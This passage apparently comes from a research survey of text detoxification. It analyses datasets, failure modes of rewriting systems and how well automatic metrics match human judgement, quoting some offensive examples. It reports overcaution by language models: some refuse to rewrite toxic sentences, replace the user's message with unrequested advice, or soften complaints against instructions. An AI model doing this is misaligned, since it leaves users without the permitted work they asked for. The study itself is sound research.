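The Japanese figure is stronger evidence. Dementieva and colleagues report that the annotator skipped posts that were entirely toxic or not toxic at all, and that most of the skipped posts were entirely toxic. The posts came from an anonymous discussion board and contained words from a list of inappropriate terms, so the share would probably be higher on a site where people use their names. The organisers don't say why they left out 404 Tatar texts. They needed 600 per language and may have had enough.

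The organisers screened the French texts by asking Llama 3.1 70B whether each toxic sentence could be rewritten without drastically changing its content. Among sentences from Reddit, the model rejected about half of those scoring at least 75 out of 100 for toxicity and 22% of those scoring between 50 and 75. Ruder sentences are plausibly harder to rewrite, but safety training may also make a model reject a sentence because it is shocking. The overview reports no human check of the rejected sentences.

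The Chinese data come from *Chinese Toxic Language Mitigation via Sentiment Polarity Consistent Rewrites* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Its dataset, ToxiRewriteCN, pairs toxic texts with civil versions that keep the emotional tone. Before rewriting began, the team removed hate speech and attacks on groups, used a language model to check the remaining texts for toxicity, and confirmed by hand that they were suitable. The annotators still discarded 709 of the 5,132 texts as not toxic and another 2,856 as too toxic, which was 65% of the texts they considered toxic.

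More than half of the texts had passed one human check for suitability and failed the next, so whether a text can be rewritten is largely a matter of judgement. It also depends on how much the rewrite must preserve, since a text may have a civil version but none that is equally angry. Wang and colleagues argue that scores on the Chinese part of the PAN test data are misleading because it contains many hateful sentences unsuited to rewriting. If they are right, some of the poor results in Chinese are due to the selection of sentences rather than the systems.

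Khondaker and colleagues use the term "non-detoxifiability" for cases where a toxic text can't be made civil without changing its meaning. Earlier projects mostly left such texts out of their training data, so their models never learned to handle them. DetoxLLM rewrites them anyway, then uses a second model, based on BERT, to compare the rewrite with the original and warn the user if the meaning has changed. Warning the user is more honest than presenting every rewrite as faithful, but the BERT model was trained on ChatGPT's labels for which pairs mean the same. Taken literally, the definition of non-detoxifiability also covers nearly every insult. Dale and colleagues write that removing toxicity "inevitably" changes part of the meaning, so a warning is useful only if it ignores the changes needed to remove the toxicity.

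### What "he is a moron" says

Insults are hard to rewrite faithfully because no civil sentence does everything an insult does. Someone who writes "He is a moron" claims that the man lacks intelligence, expresses contempt for him and invites the reader to share it, usually in response to something he has said or done.

| Rewrite | What it keeps | What it loses or changes |
|---|---|---|
| "He is wrong" | the writer's disagreement with him | the low opinion of his abilities and the contempt; it also adds that a particular claim or decision of his is mistaken |
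| "I think poorly of his judgement" | a low opinion of the man himself, beyond any one decision | the contempt and the bluntness; a claim about him becomes a report of the writer's opinion |
| Deleting the sentence | nothing | the whole remark |
| "He is not very intelligent" | nearly the whole claim | some of the contempt; it is still an insult |

Of the three rewrites that leave some text, "He is wrong" is the most polite but the least accurate, because being wrong is different from being stupid. "I think poorly of his judgement" is closer, though few people who write "moron" would put it that way. The last rewrite is closest to the original claim, but it fails because that claim is itself demeaning.

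The best choice depends on the surrounding text. If the comment continues "The bridge will cost twice what he promised", most editors would probably delete the insult, leaving a complaint that anyone can check. If the man is running for mayor and the comment ends after "moron", the whole point is his fitness for office, which the second rewrite preserves best. A program that receives one sentence at a time cannot distinguish these cases.

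Sometimes the hostility is the entire message. *GPT-DETOX* (2024), which prompts a language model to paraphrase toxic text, includes the sentence "i wish i could spit my unvaccinated saliva on you and your family". Two of its prompts produced "I wish you and your family well", which is civil but reverses the meaning. Another produced a hope that the saliva would not touch the family. The human reference, "i wish i could weaponize my unvaccinated saliva", drops the victims but keeps the threat. None of these is a good rewrite, and a better model would not find one, because a wish to harm somebody has no neutral equivalent. A program would do better to tell the writer that the sentence cannot be made neutral.

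### Whether anger is style or content

Most texts fall between these extremes, and how much a rewrite loses then depends on what counts as content. The French references are a good example. Dementieva and colleagues asked the language model Qwen2.5-72B to compare the expert's 600 rewrites with the originals:

| Verdict on the French rewrites | Share |
|---|---|
| Same content | 10.8% |
| Slight change in tone | 61.6% |
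| Less emotional intensity | 24.3% |
| Content not fully preserved | 3.0% |
| Content not preserved | 0.3% |

The organisers take this as evidence that the rewrites preserve content well, and about 97% of them are faithful if tone is only style. But if tone is part of the content, 89% of them changed it, even though an experienced linguist wrote them and the screening had already removed the hardest sentences. A language model judged the rewrites, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the disagreement over whether tone counts as content would remain with any judge.

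Some researchers consider a text's emotional force disposable. *Mitigating Text Toxicity with Counterfactual Generation* (2024) defines the task as preserving the "non-toxic meaning" of a text, which implies that toxicity has a meaning but that the rewrite need not keep it. *Multi-Agent Large Language Model Based Emotional Detoxification Through Personalized Intensity Control* (2026) goes further, although it deals with sensational text rather than insults. Its system instructs GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, to lower the emotional intensity while keeping all facts, names, numbers and the core meaning. A separate model then checks whether the rewrite contradicts the original. A calm version of an angry text does not contradict it, so this check does not count the lost anger as a loss.

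The argument for this view is reasonable. Two people can agree on every fact about the library's opening hours while only one of them is angry, so the anger adds no fact about the library. A reader who wants to know what happened may well prefer the text without it.

Wang and colleagues take the opposite position, regarding anger, sarcasm and dissatisfaction as part of what a user means. In their example, a customer complains rudely about a slow delivery. A word filter blocks the complaint, and a polite rewrite leads the customer service agent to misjudge how upset the customer is. A version that is civil but still plainly annoyed gets the problem dealt with, because the agent can tell how serious the matter is to the customer.

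This seems right for complaints, petitions and political comments, whose writers often want others to know how strongly they feel. *AraDetox* warns that detoxification can sanitise legitimate political expression and weaken the writer's stance. But the argument works better for anger than for contempt. "I am furious that the library will be closed on Saturdays" expresses as much anger as any insult without demeaning anybody, whereas expressing contempt for a person is already an insult. The selection of texts in ToxiRewriteCN reflects this difference. Its most frequent toxic word is the Chinese for "disgusting", which mostly expresses displeasure, while the team removed any attacks on people it found.

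### Asking models to keep the anger

Prompts increasingly specify that rewrites should be civil but keep the original emotion. The one in *Text Detoxification* specifies the original "emotional tone", and the Hebrew annotators for PAN 2025 were told not to soften the text too much. Wang and colleagues measured how well 17 language models do this in Chinese. They trained a classifier to label rewrites as still toxic, neutral (civil with the emotion intact) or overly polite. The table shows five of the models.

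| Model | Still toxic | Neutral | Overly polite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18.3% | 67.2% | 14.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.9% | 57.8% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.4% | 58.6% | 5.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 38.5% | 56.8% | 4.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.0% | 43.4% | 21.5% |

DeepSeek-R1 and o1 produced the right tone about equally often but made different mistakes. DeepSeek-R1's failed rewrites were split almost evenly between toxic and overly polite, while most of o1's were still toxic. Llama 3 8B, the smallest model in the table, often made both mistakes, which suggests that it lacks skill at the task. GPT-4o did best of all 17 models but still missed the right tone in a third of its rewrites. It succeeded on 79% of single sentences but had much more trouble with long conversations, in which hostility builds up over several messages.

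The classifier may also misclassify well-preserved anger as toxicity. Gemini 2.5 Pro removed 98% of the words that annotators had marked as toxic, yet the classifier classified 31% of its rewrites as toxic. Some of these rewrites may have expressed contempt in other words, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the classifier flags models for keeping the emotion intense. If so, a system tuned to satisfy such a classifier will learn to replace anger with bland politeness.

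Wang and colleagues asked people to compare 100 pairs of rewrites and choose the version that better preserved the user's intent while removing toxicity. People preferred the version that kept the emotion in 79 cases and the polite version in 21. Wang and colleagues take this as support for their approach, but their question favours the version that keeps the tone. Recipients of the messages might answer differently.

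In a larger test, *AraDetox* prompted GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to rewrite 10,500 hostile Arabic posts while preserving their target, stance and sentiment. Each model wrote one version in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, and three in regional dialects. One published rewrite turns "No, you are the dog, you pig" into "No, rather, you are the one behaving in an unacceptable manner", which keeps the accusation and most of the retort. Three native speakers rated the rewrites of 300 posts, and three sentiment classifiers measured how many texts were negative before and after rewriting.

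| Rewrites | Offence removed | Meaning preserved | New content added | Fall in share of negative texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, standard Arabic | 87% | 86% | 13% | 21–23 points |
| GPT-5, dialects | 87–88% | 92% | 24–25% | 2–6 points |
| Gemini, standard Arabic | 93% | 93% | 12% | 15–19 points |
| Gemini, dialects | 92% | 89–92% | 14–18% | 3–7 points |

The classifiers rated between 72% and 75% of the original posts as negative. When writing in standard Arabic, both models made the posts much milder, against the prompt's instructions. When writing in the dialects, they removed about as much offence but kept nearly all of the negativity. Much of the softening in standard Arabic was therefore probably unnecessary, and may come from its formal register. Another possible explanation is that the classifiers rate informal Arabic as more negative regardless of its content. However, about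 a quarter of GPT-5's dialect versions contain something the original did not.

The human ratings complicate the argument that sentiment is part of a text's content. Gemini's standard Arabic versions were much less negative than the originals, yet annotators rated them highest of the eight sets of rewrites for preserving meaning. The annotators could answer only yes or no, and most evidently did not count a milder tone as a change of meaning.

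## How rewrites fail

A system's average score is little help in identifying what may be wrong with the single rewrite a user receives. The table lists the main ways a rewrite can fail, with invented examples based on the comment "Only an idiot would close the library on Saturdays, when working people are free."

| Failure | What the reader gets |
|---|---|
| The insult remains | Only a fool would close the library on Saturdays, when working people are free. |
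| A vital part disappears | Working people are free on Saturdays. |
| A substitute changes the meaning | Only a student would close the library on Saturdays, when working people are free. |
| The opinion flips | Closing the library on Saturdays is a sensible decision. |
| New content appears | Closing the library on Saturdays is a bad decision, and so are the new parking fees. |
| The complaint fades | It might be nice to look at the library's Saturday hours some time. |
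| Advice replaces the message | Please be respectful when you discuss the library. |

Perfect rewrites were rare in 2021. Dale and colleagues called a rewrite perfect if all three annotators gave it full marks for style, content and fluency. 20% of ParaGeDi's rewrites met this standard, compared with 14% of CondBERT's and about 1.5% of Mask&Infill's. The same annotators' joint scores were much higher because they are averages, which give credit for half marks.

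However, the standard is strict, because a perfect rewrite needs nine full marks. If each mark had an independent 84% chance of being full, only 21% of rewrites would be perfect. Some of the imperfect rewrites would probably have satisfied most readers. Distorted meaning was the main fault in all three systems.

### Insults that survive

*Text Detoxification* compares YOPO, a T5 model with specially tuned prompts, with DetoxLLM. YOPO left more of its rewrites toxic, while DetoxLLM strayed further from the original text. On the ParaDetox test sentences, a classifier rated 18% of YOPO's rewrites as toxic, compared with 5% of DetoxLLM's, which is about the same as for human rewriters. DetoxLLM's rewrites had an average similarity of 59% to the originals, compared with 77% for the human versions and 89% for YOPO's. DetoxLLM had not been trained on this dataset, which may have lowered its score.

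Large commercial models seldom leave toxic words in place. In tests on Chinese text by Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o removed 97% of the words that annotators marked as toxic. Llama 3 8B removed 83%, and Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba model, removed 73%.

A rewrite can remove an insult and still be hostile. The PAN entry in *ylmmcl at Multilingual Text Detoxification 2025* rewrote a comment containing "worthless scum like you" so that it began "People like you can't keep". The new sentence has no name-calling, but it is still confrontational.

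Removing swear words with a word list can leave fragments of them in the text. Totok and colleagues tried a program that cuts a listed swear word out of any longer word that contains it. If the list has a verb but not the noun formed by adding "er", those two letters stay in the sentence. On English, this program had a joint score of 0.430, compared with 0.473 for one that deletes the whole word.

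### Missing parts and wrong substitutes

Deleting an insult works when the rest of the sentence makes sense without it. ParaGeDi turned "start there first you idiot!" into "Let's start there first", which keeps the meaning. It also turned a complaint about "this miscegenation crap" into "Why do we need to have it?", so a reader can no longer tell what the writer objects to. The 2025 PAN entry reduced "You're a b\*\*\*h and you know it" to "You know it".

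Human editors can also change a comment's meaning when they remove offensive language. For *APPDIA* (Atwell, Hassan and Alikhani, 2022), three sociolinguists rewrote offensive Reddit comments. One comment asked, with a swear word, what backward country somebody lived in. The edited version, "What country do you live in?", removes the contempt and leaves an ordinary question.

Replacing a word is riskier than deleting it, because the new word adds a meaning of its own. Dale and colleagues read the output and judged that ParaGeDi conveyed the meaning more or less adequately in half the cases and CondBERT in fewer than 40%. CondBERT often chose near-opposites, changing "selfish" to "misunderstood", "racists" to "politicians" and "to troll and harass" to "to try out and help".

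CondBERT's reliance on embedding similarity helps explain this. People use "selfish" and "misunderstood" in similar sentences, so a model that has learned from context alone may treat them as similar in meaning. The penalty on toxic words also removes many of the true synonyms, leaving mostly kinder words with different meanings.

ParaGeDi made a different mistake, replacing insults with words that look like them. "Stop behaving like fascist thugs" became "Stop looking at fascism", and a vulgar noun became "cut". A mocking nickname that ended in the same noun came out as "Linuxcune", with only the last letter changed. This suggests that the paraphraser copies the insult piece by piece until the steering model blocks the next piece, then finishes the word another way. Dale and colleagues expected a paraphraser with more training to do better, since they had trained theirs on only 2% of the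 available paraphrases.

### Why opinions flip

CAE-T5 changed "the most idiotic post i have ever read" into "the most important thing i have read". Laugier and colleagues attribute such reversals to their training data, in which toxic comments also tend to be negative.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of the toxic training sentences criticise something and 10% praise it, while 40% of the civil sentences criticise and 60% praise. If the two collections are the same size, the probability that a sentence comes from the civil one is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.90) = 31% for a critical sentence and 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.10) = 86% for a praising one. A model that learns to write like the civil collection therefore learns to praise as well as to be polite. Changing "idiotic" to "mistaken" makes a sentence more polite, but changing it to "important" also turns criticism into praise, which makes the sentence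 more like the civil collection.

The round trip in CAE-T5's training does little to prevent rewrites that reverse the meaning of a comment. A model that always turns attacks into praise can learn to turn praise back into attacks, and so recover the original. Training on pairs written by people is a better safeguard, because those pairs match rude criticism with polite criticism.

This explanation is plausible, but Laugier and colleagues did not test it, for instance by training on collections with equal shares of criticism. They also did not count the reversals.

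A model trained on human-written pairs can still change a comment's political stance. *APPDIA* fine-tuned DialoGPT, a Microsoft language model trained on Reddit conversations, on about 1,600 such pairs. The model turned an attack on Republicans for inventing stories about themselves into the same attack on Democrats. The comment remained negative, so the link between toxicity and negativity can't explain this error. Changing a comment's political stance is especially harmful if the rewrite appears under the writer's name.

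### Content nobody asked for

Laugier and colleagues checked 100 randomly chosen CAE-T5 rewrites for added material. They found hallucination (fluent but unrelated content) in 34% and "supererogation" (related but unnecessary content) in 17%. A rewrite could contain both, so between 34% and 51% had at least one. With a sample of 100, the true hallucination rate could be about nine percentage points higher or lower.

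Many of the hallucinations affected only part of the sentence. One comment said, with a swear word, that half of all teachers do not care. CAE-T5 returned "50% of teachers don't have a phd in anything", a factual claim the writer never made. Hallucinations were more common in longer comments. This fits the design of the model, which compresses comments of any length into a single vector.

Small additions are easy to miss. CAE-T5 changed "blaming trudeau and the government is just stupid" to "blaming trudeau and the liberal government is just wrong". Trudeau did lead a Liberal government, but the writer had not mentioned the party.

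Newer models still add content that wasn't in the original, as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did in *AraDetox*. *AraDetox* and the earlier CAE-T5 study defined additions differently, so comparing their figures can't show how much the problem has shrunk.

### Softened complaints and unwanted advice

A rewrite that turns the complaint about the library's hours into a vague suggestion is useless to the person complaining. Wang and colleagues compare such rewrites to customer-service language. Their classifier rated 25% of DeepSeek-R1's rewrites of single Chinese sentences as overly polite, along with 15% of GPT-4o's and 6% of o1's. The excess politeness probably comes from training chatbots to be courteous, which suits their own answers but not text they write for someone who is annoyed.

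Sometimes a model replies to the writer instead of rewriting the message. Khondaker and colleagues print a ChatGPT-written example for DetoxLLM in which a crude insult aimed at a user called GabrielF becomes "Please refrain from using offensive language, GabrielF." If the writer posted this, they would be accusing the person they insulted of being offensive. A model trained on such examples may learn to scold instead of paraphrasing.

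The 2025 PAN entry produced advice in a different way. It ran a classifier on each rewrite and rewrote the text again if the probability of toxicity was above 0.5. According to *ylmmcl at Multilingual Text Detoxification 2025*, the second attempt was occasionally just "Please be kind", whatever the original was about. The classifier checked only for toxicity, so a phrase with none of the original content could pass. The system also sometimes returned part of its instructions, "Pay attention to toxic words:". Neither paper reports how often its system gave advice.

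The Hebrew team for PAN 2025 tried to prevent these faults. A language model drafted the civil versions, and its prompt included examples of unsolicited advice as something to avoid. Annotators then corrected the drafts. Dementieva and colleagues list what they had to look for:

- too much softening;
- missing key content;
- new information;
- imprecise synonyms;
- toxic language left in place.

The list works well as a checklist for reviewing machine rewrites, but it does not show how common each fault was. Wang and colleagues report how often annotators edited Chinese drafts by Qwen-Max, a large Alibaba model. Of the 1,567 drafts for texts that the annotators considered suitable, they accepted 482 unchanged and edited the other 1,085, or 69%. Wang and colleagues do not say what was wrong with the drafts, and some of the edits may have been matters of taste.

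### Offence without offensive words

Many remarks offend through what they imply. *ToxiFrench* (2025), a study of toxicity detection in French, lists several ways they do this. A microaggression looks neutral but conveys condescension. A dog-whistle is a coded phrase that a particular group understands as hateful. A writer can also present a violent idea as normal or pass off hostility as a joke.

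Ordinary nouns can be insults too. Totok and colleagues give the Spanish words for "balloon", used for a fat person, and "mailbox", used for someone with a large mouth. In English, "carrot" can be a taunt for someone with red hair. A word list that contained "carrot" would catch the taunt but also flag harmless uses, such as in recipes.

Systems trained mainly on swearing tend to replace offensive words but keep the offensive meaning. When a message demanded that someone describe their breasts, the 2025 PAN entry only replaced the slang term with "breasts", which left the harassing demand in place. The team suggested "Tell me about yourself and I'll stop" as a better version, although that is a different request.

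Threats in plain language cause the same difficulty. A Reddit user in *APPDIA* wanted protesters to drag a politician out of his home and put him on public trial. The sociolinguists rewrote this to say that protesters "should go for a public trial". Their version omits the violence, which was a large part of what the user proposed.

*ylmmcl at Multilingual Text Detoxification 2025* reports that its system often failed on sarcasm and subtle stereotypes but gives no count. The team examined only 20 outputs in each language other than English and relied on GPT-4o's translations of them, so it may have missed some implied meanings. MaRCo's tests on subtle prejudice remain among the few that compare several systems on such text.

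The standard test data contain little implicit toxicity. For the Hebrew part of PAN 2025, a language model sorted comments into explicitly offensive, implicitly offensive and inoffensive, and the organisers kept only the explicit ones. They found the Japanese texts and many of the Tatar ones by searching for listed words. The Hinglish texts are an exception, since some come from posts an earlier project had labelled "covertly aggressive". A high average score at PAN is therefore weak evidence that a system handles implicit toxicity well.

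The opposite error is to flag inoffensive text. The classifier that Atwell and colleagues used flagged the sentence "a rape victim should not be the one to blame". *ToxiFrench* distinguishes quoting abuse to report it from quoting it with approval, and a rewriter needs to do the same. Otherwise it might turn "He called me an idiot in front of the class" into "He disagreed with me in front of the class", which falsifies a complaint about bullying.

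### Insults that depend on the conversation

Whether words are insulting can depend on the situation and the listener. "You must be so proud" congratulates a parent whose child has won a prize but mocks one whose child has just been arrested. Totok and colleagues describe a Tatar word that originally meant "christened" and is now a strong insult among Muslims, while Christians may hear it as neutral or even positive. The Tatar word for "dog" is usually an insult, but speakers also use it to praise a job well done.

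*APPDIA* was an early attempt to take the conversation into account. Atwell and colleagues collected comments that a classifier had flagged and moderators later removed from 14 Reddit forums, along with the post or comment each one answered. Sociolinguists rewrote about 2,000 of the removed comments and discarded any they could not make inoffensive without changing the intent. The researchers then trained three language models on the pairs of original and rewritten comments.

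They also tried adding discourse relations to DialoGPT's input, as special tokens alongside the comment. A discourse relation describes how two pieces of text are connected, such as by cause and effect or by contrast. One program labelled the relation between a comment and the text it answered, and others labelled relations within the comment.

| Rewrites by | Accepted as inoffensive | BLEU with the original |
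|---|---|---|
| BART | 44.7% | 76.2 |
| T5 | 51.3% | 74.8 |
| DialoGPT | 66.3% | 45.3 |
| DialoGPT with discourse relations | 67.7% | 49.6 |
| Sociolinguists | 68% | 60.1 |

BART and T5 stayed close to the original wording and left much of the offence in place. DialoGPT's rewrites passed the classifier almost as often as the sociolinguists' rewrites but kept far less of the original wording. Adding discourse labels recovered some of that wording. For "Youre soft as baby s\*\*\*", DialoGPT wrote "Youre being so rude" without the labels and "Youre quite soft" with them.

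One of the sociolinguists compared 100 pairs of outputs without knowing which model had written which. The version with labels preserved the content better in 48 pairs and plain DialoGPT in 36, with no difference in the rest. A lead of this size could be due to chance. The gap was wider, at 56% to 30%, when Atwell and colleagues counted only comments that contained discourse relations.

DialoGPT received only a label for how a comment related to the earlier one, not the earlier comment itself, so it could not learn that "You must be so proud" followed news of an arrest. The classifier also evaluated each rewrite in isolation, so it would have missed any insult that is only apparent from the conversation. The experiment therefore provides almost no evidence that the labels helped the model recognise hidden offence, although they did help it keep the writer's meaning.

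Today's chatbots can process an entire conversation but still have trouble detoxifying one. Wang and colleagues found that a classifier accepted 97% of GPT-4o's rewrites of single sentences as non-toxic, but less than 56% of its rewrites of dialogues with several turns. Length explains only part of the drop. One toxic turn can make a whole dialogue fail, but if GPT-4o had handled each turn as well as it handled single sentences, about 64% of even the longest dialogues, which had 13 turns, would have passed.

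The share of overly polite rewrites did not rise in these dialogues, so the models mostly overlooked hostility instead of overcorrecting it. The exact percentages are uncertain because the dataset contains only 34 such dialogues.

### Disguised spellings and emoji

Many Chinese characters sound alike, so writers can get an insult past a filter that matches characters by replacing the insult's characters with harmless ones that are pronounced the same. Readers still recognize the insult by its sound, as English readers might with "phool". Emoji can also replace an offensive word or change the tone of a sentence, as when somebody puts a clown emoji after a politician's name.

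Wang and colleagues included 39 texts with sound-alike spellings and 49 with offensive emoji. All kinds of models removed toxicity much less reliably from these texts than from plain sentences. Models that performed about equally well on plain sentences also differed far more on these texts. As in the long dialogues, more of the output remained toxic, but the output did not become more polite. With so few examples, these results are better evidence that the weakness exists than of its size.

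When Wang and colleagues used Qwen-Max to draft rewrites, they instructed it to leave non-toxic emoji unchanged, so it first had to identify which emoji were part of the insult. The organisers of PAN 2025 avoided this problem in Hinglish by stripping all emoji from the posts, which made the data cleaner but also removed a kind of offence that real users produce.

A disguised insult can also distort the measurements, because if the classifier that grades the output doesn't detect the disguise, it counts an unchanged insult as a success. Training on disguised text helps, as the Korean dataset with deliberate misspellings showed, but writers can keep inventing new disguises.

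### What has improved

Large language models have made the crudest errors rare, at least in widely used languages. They can find a word that fits the sentence instead of replacing every swear word with "big" or "compelling". Wang and colleagues conclude that even medium-sized models now produce fluent rewrites with much the same content as the original, and that the hard part is recognising subtle offence and keeping the right tone.

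Progress is less even in other languages and with older models. For the 2025 PAN entry, built on SmurfCat's mT0 model, 92% of English rewrites passed the toxicity classifier, compared with only 47% in Hinglish and 28% in Chinese. Its Chinese output was often fragmentary, and its Amharic sentences sometimes lacked a subject or an object. The team blames a shortage of training examples for the Hinglish and Amharic results. The cause is less clear for Chinese, where the system had 400 training pairs.

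Chatbots also make errors that the older systems could not. They may refuse to rewrite a toxic sentence, as Llama 3.1 8B often did. When they do rewrite one, they often restructure the entire sentence and lose some of the meaning, according to *Text Detoxification*.

Most of these analyses date from 2025, and companies have since released stronger models, so errors that depend on tone or on an earlier message may now be less common than these figures suggest. *AraDetox*, from 2026, shows that additions and softening still occurred with GPT-5.

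### Hateful claims in polite words

A rewrite can meet every condition of the task and still be harmful. Suppose a program rewrites "Those filthy islanders are all thieves", a comment about the people of a fictional island, as "Residents of the island have a strong tendency towards theft". Many toxicity classifiers would accept the new sentence, which is fluent and close in meaning to the original. But it still demeans a whole population, and it now sounds like a research finding.

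*ToxiFrench* treats such language as toxic in its own right. Its category "pseudo-rational manipulation" covers texts that make a toxic position seem normal by appearing scientifically or logically rigorous. "Deceptive benevolence" covers hateful ideas in a polite or caring form. A detoxification program can turn open abuse into either, even if the writer has no skill. HSPD did something close to this when it replaced an antisemitic slur with "the Jews" and kept the conspiracy theory.

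Rewriting a toxic claim in neutral wording may make it more acceptable. Readers can recognize the writer's attitude from a slur, and automatic filters can detect it, but a polite version may get past both. This concern is reasonable, though the studies of rewriting systems described so far measured whether rewrites were civil and faithful, not whether they persuaded anyone. But rewriting also spares the targets a slur, and a claim in plain words is easier to dispute than a string of abuse.

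A stricter classifier would only partly solve the problem. If it labelled the claim about the islanders as toxic in any wording, the polite version would fail the style condition. But a version without the claim would fail the content condition, because the claim is the content the rewrite has to preserve. No rewrite could then satisfy both conditions, so the program would have to decline to rewrite the text.

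Researchers have mostly dealt with this by leaving hateful texts out of their data. But users of a public tool can submit whatever they like, so the tool needs a way to identify messages that are unsuitable for rewriting. A classifier that responds mainly to rude words is poorly suited to this task.

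## How well the scores agree with human judgement

A toxicity classifier that responds mainly to rude words may label a hateful claim non-toxic if it is worded politely. Researchers also use classifiers like this to evaluate rewriting systems, so the classifiers' mistakes affect the published results. To find out how far to trust a metric, researchers ask people to rate a set of rewrites and check whether the metric ranks them in the same order.

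### Rank correlation

The usual measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ. It is 1 if the metric and the people produce the same ranking, around 0 if the two rankings are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For n rewrites without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)),

where dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of rewrite i. The table applies the formula to content preservation in five rewrites of "Only an idiot would close the library on Saturdays", with invented scores.

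| Rewrite | People's score | Rank | Embedding similarity | Rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing the library on Saturdays is a bad decision | 0.9 | 1 | 0.80 | 3 | 4 |
| It makes no sense to close the library on Saturdays | 0.8 | 2 | 0.82 | 2 | 0 |
| The library is closed on Saturdays | 0.4 | 3 | 0.70 | 4 | 1 |
| Only an expert would close the library on Saturdays | 0.1 | 4 | 0.93 | 1 | 9 |
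| Please respect the library | 0.0 | 5 | 0.35 | 5 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 14, so ρ = 1 − 84/120 = 0.30. Most of the disagreement comes from the "expert" sentence, which reverses the opinion but changes only one word. Without that sentence, ρ would be 0.80. The same metric can therefore look good or poor depending on which rewrites the test contains.

Rank correlation also does not show whether the scores are too high or too low overall. A classifier that overrates every rewrite by the same amount has the same ρ as an accurate one, even though it makes every system look more civil than it is.

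A metric that is unreliable for single rewrites may still rank whole systems well, because random errors cancel out in an average. Across the eight PAN 2024 systems compared earlier, ρ between the automatic and human scores is 0.81, mainly because the weak baselines score lowest on both. Among the four systems that people rated highest, ρ is −0.40. Four systems are too few for a precise figure, but the one people rated highest had the lowest automatic score of the four.

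### Metrics and raters in 2021

Dale and colleagues compared six metrics with their annotators' ratings of rewrites by ParaGeDi, CondBERT and Mask&Infill.

| Criterion | Metric | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Style | classifier's confidence | 0.59 |
| Style | classifier's yes-or-no verdict | 0.51 |
| Content | embedding similarity to the original | 0.34 |
| Content | BLEU with the original | 0.19 |
| Fluency | acceptability classifier | 0.54 |
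| Fluency | GPT-2 perplexity | 0.45 |

A classifier's confidence score matches human judgement better than its yes-or-no label because the label doesn't distinguish a borderline rewrite from a clearly civil one. The content metrics agree least with human judgement. Embedding similarity has a correlation of 0.34 with human rankings of the rewrites, so it accounts for only about 12% of the variation in those rankings.

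People also disagreed with each other. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among raters as

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

The agreement coefficient is 1 if the raters always agree and 0 if they agree no more than chance would produce. Dale and colleagues' annotators reached 0.52 for fluency, 0.42 for style and only 0.31 for content. Their content ratings disagreed 69% as much as randomly shuffled ratings would.

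Noisy ratings limit how closely any metric can match them. If we treat α = 0.31 as the reliability of a single rater, the average of three raters has a reliability of 3 × 0.31 / (1 + 2 × 0.31) = 0.57. Even a perfect metric would correlate with that average at only about √0.57 = 0.76. This rough calculation suggests that disagreement among raters explains only part of the low correlation for content, since 0.34 is less than half of 0.76.

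Agreement on content is much higher when errors are clear. *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics* (Pauli, Augenstein and Assent, 2025) reports an α of 0.768 for content on a test set with deliberate errors. The low agreement in 2021 may therefore come mostly from borderline cases, such as whether "weird" is a fair substitute for "idiotic".

For the Hebrew part of PAN 2025, two people independently corrected a language model's drafts of 100 rewrites. Dementieva and colleagues report an average embedding similarity between the two versions of 0.89 with one encoder and 0.94 with another, and describe this as strong agreement. But starting from the same drafts probably made the versions more alike, and embedding similarity can be high even between texts that express opposite opinions.

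### When people score below machines

Another way to check a metric is to score rewrites by people, which should usually score high. However, crowdworkers' rewrites got an overall score of 0.404 on the metrics Laugier and colleagues used, lower than the 0.466 for the team's own model, CAE-T5.

The crowdworkers did better than CAE-T5 on both style (82% against 75%) and similarity to the original (73.8% against 70.0%). CAE-T5 got the higher overall score, a geometric mean that includes perplexity, only because its text had lower perplexity. Without perplexity, the crowdworkers would lead by 0.78 to 0.72. Lower perplexity means more predictable wording, which alone would not make a reader prefer a rewrite. The comparison is imperfect because the people and the model rewrote different comments, and the researchers doubted the quality of some of the crowdworkers' answers.

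Dale and colleagues' sentiment classifier accepted only 81% of people's rewrites of restaurant and business reviews, although all the rewrites were presumably correct. The researchers concluded that style scores above 81% are unreliable and that small differences in style accuracy mean little. The ranking of the systems also depended on the metric. ParaGeDi had the best joint score of the seven systems but came second to last in BLEU measured against the human rewrites, with 0.038 on a scale from 0 to 1. DualRL had the highest BLEU score, 0.152.

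Human rewrites can also have faults. When the PAN organisers used a language model to check the 600 French reference rewrites, it rated 96% as not offensive and most of the rest as mildly offensive. A system that scores above the references may have written better text or exploited a weakness in the metric, and only a direct comparison by people can show which.

### The nine-language study

Protasov and colleagues ran the largest test of detoxification metrics, using the human ratings from PAN 2024. Their data contain 16,600 pairs, each made up of a toxic sentence and a rewrite by one of 20 systems. The toxic sentences include 100 in each of nine languages.

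chrF, which measures shared spelling, had almost no correlation with human ratings of fluency in Arabic, Chinese, English, German and Ukrainian. XCOMET, a metric borrowed from translation, correlated positively with the fluency ratings in every language, from weakly in German and Hindi to moderately in Amharic and Russian.

For content, the simplest embedding measure, which compares the rewrite only with the toxic original, correlated best with human ratings in five languages: Amharic, Arabic, Chinese, German and Hindi. Protasov and colleagues nevertheless recommend XCOMET, which also uses the human reference. They argue that raters may favour rewrites that stay close to the original and penalise good paraphrases.

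This argument may be right, but if the human ratings are biased towards copying, a high correlation with them is no longer clear evidence of a good metric, whether for embedding similarity or for XCOMET. A simpler explanation is that the raters judged whether the original and the rewrite meant the same, without using the reference, which gives an advantage to metrics that compare the same two texts. The case for XCOMET therefore depends more on its consistency across languages than on its rank in the comparison.

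The case for the newer joint scores is stronger. Protasov and colleagues compared PAN's 2024 score, its 2025 score and a shorter version of the 2025 score without the separate similarity measure. The 2024 score had the lowest correlation with human judgement in all nine languages, so replacing it was clearly justified. The full 2025 score had the highest correlation in Amharic, Arabic, German, Hindi and Russian, and the shorter version did in Chinese, English, Spanish and Ukrainian. The 2025 style score also agreed with human judgement better than the classifier's confidence did in every language except English.

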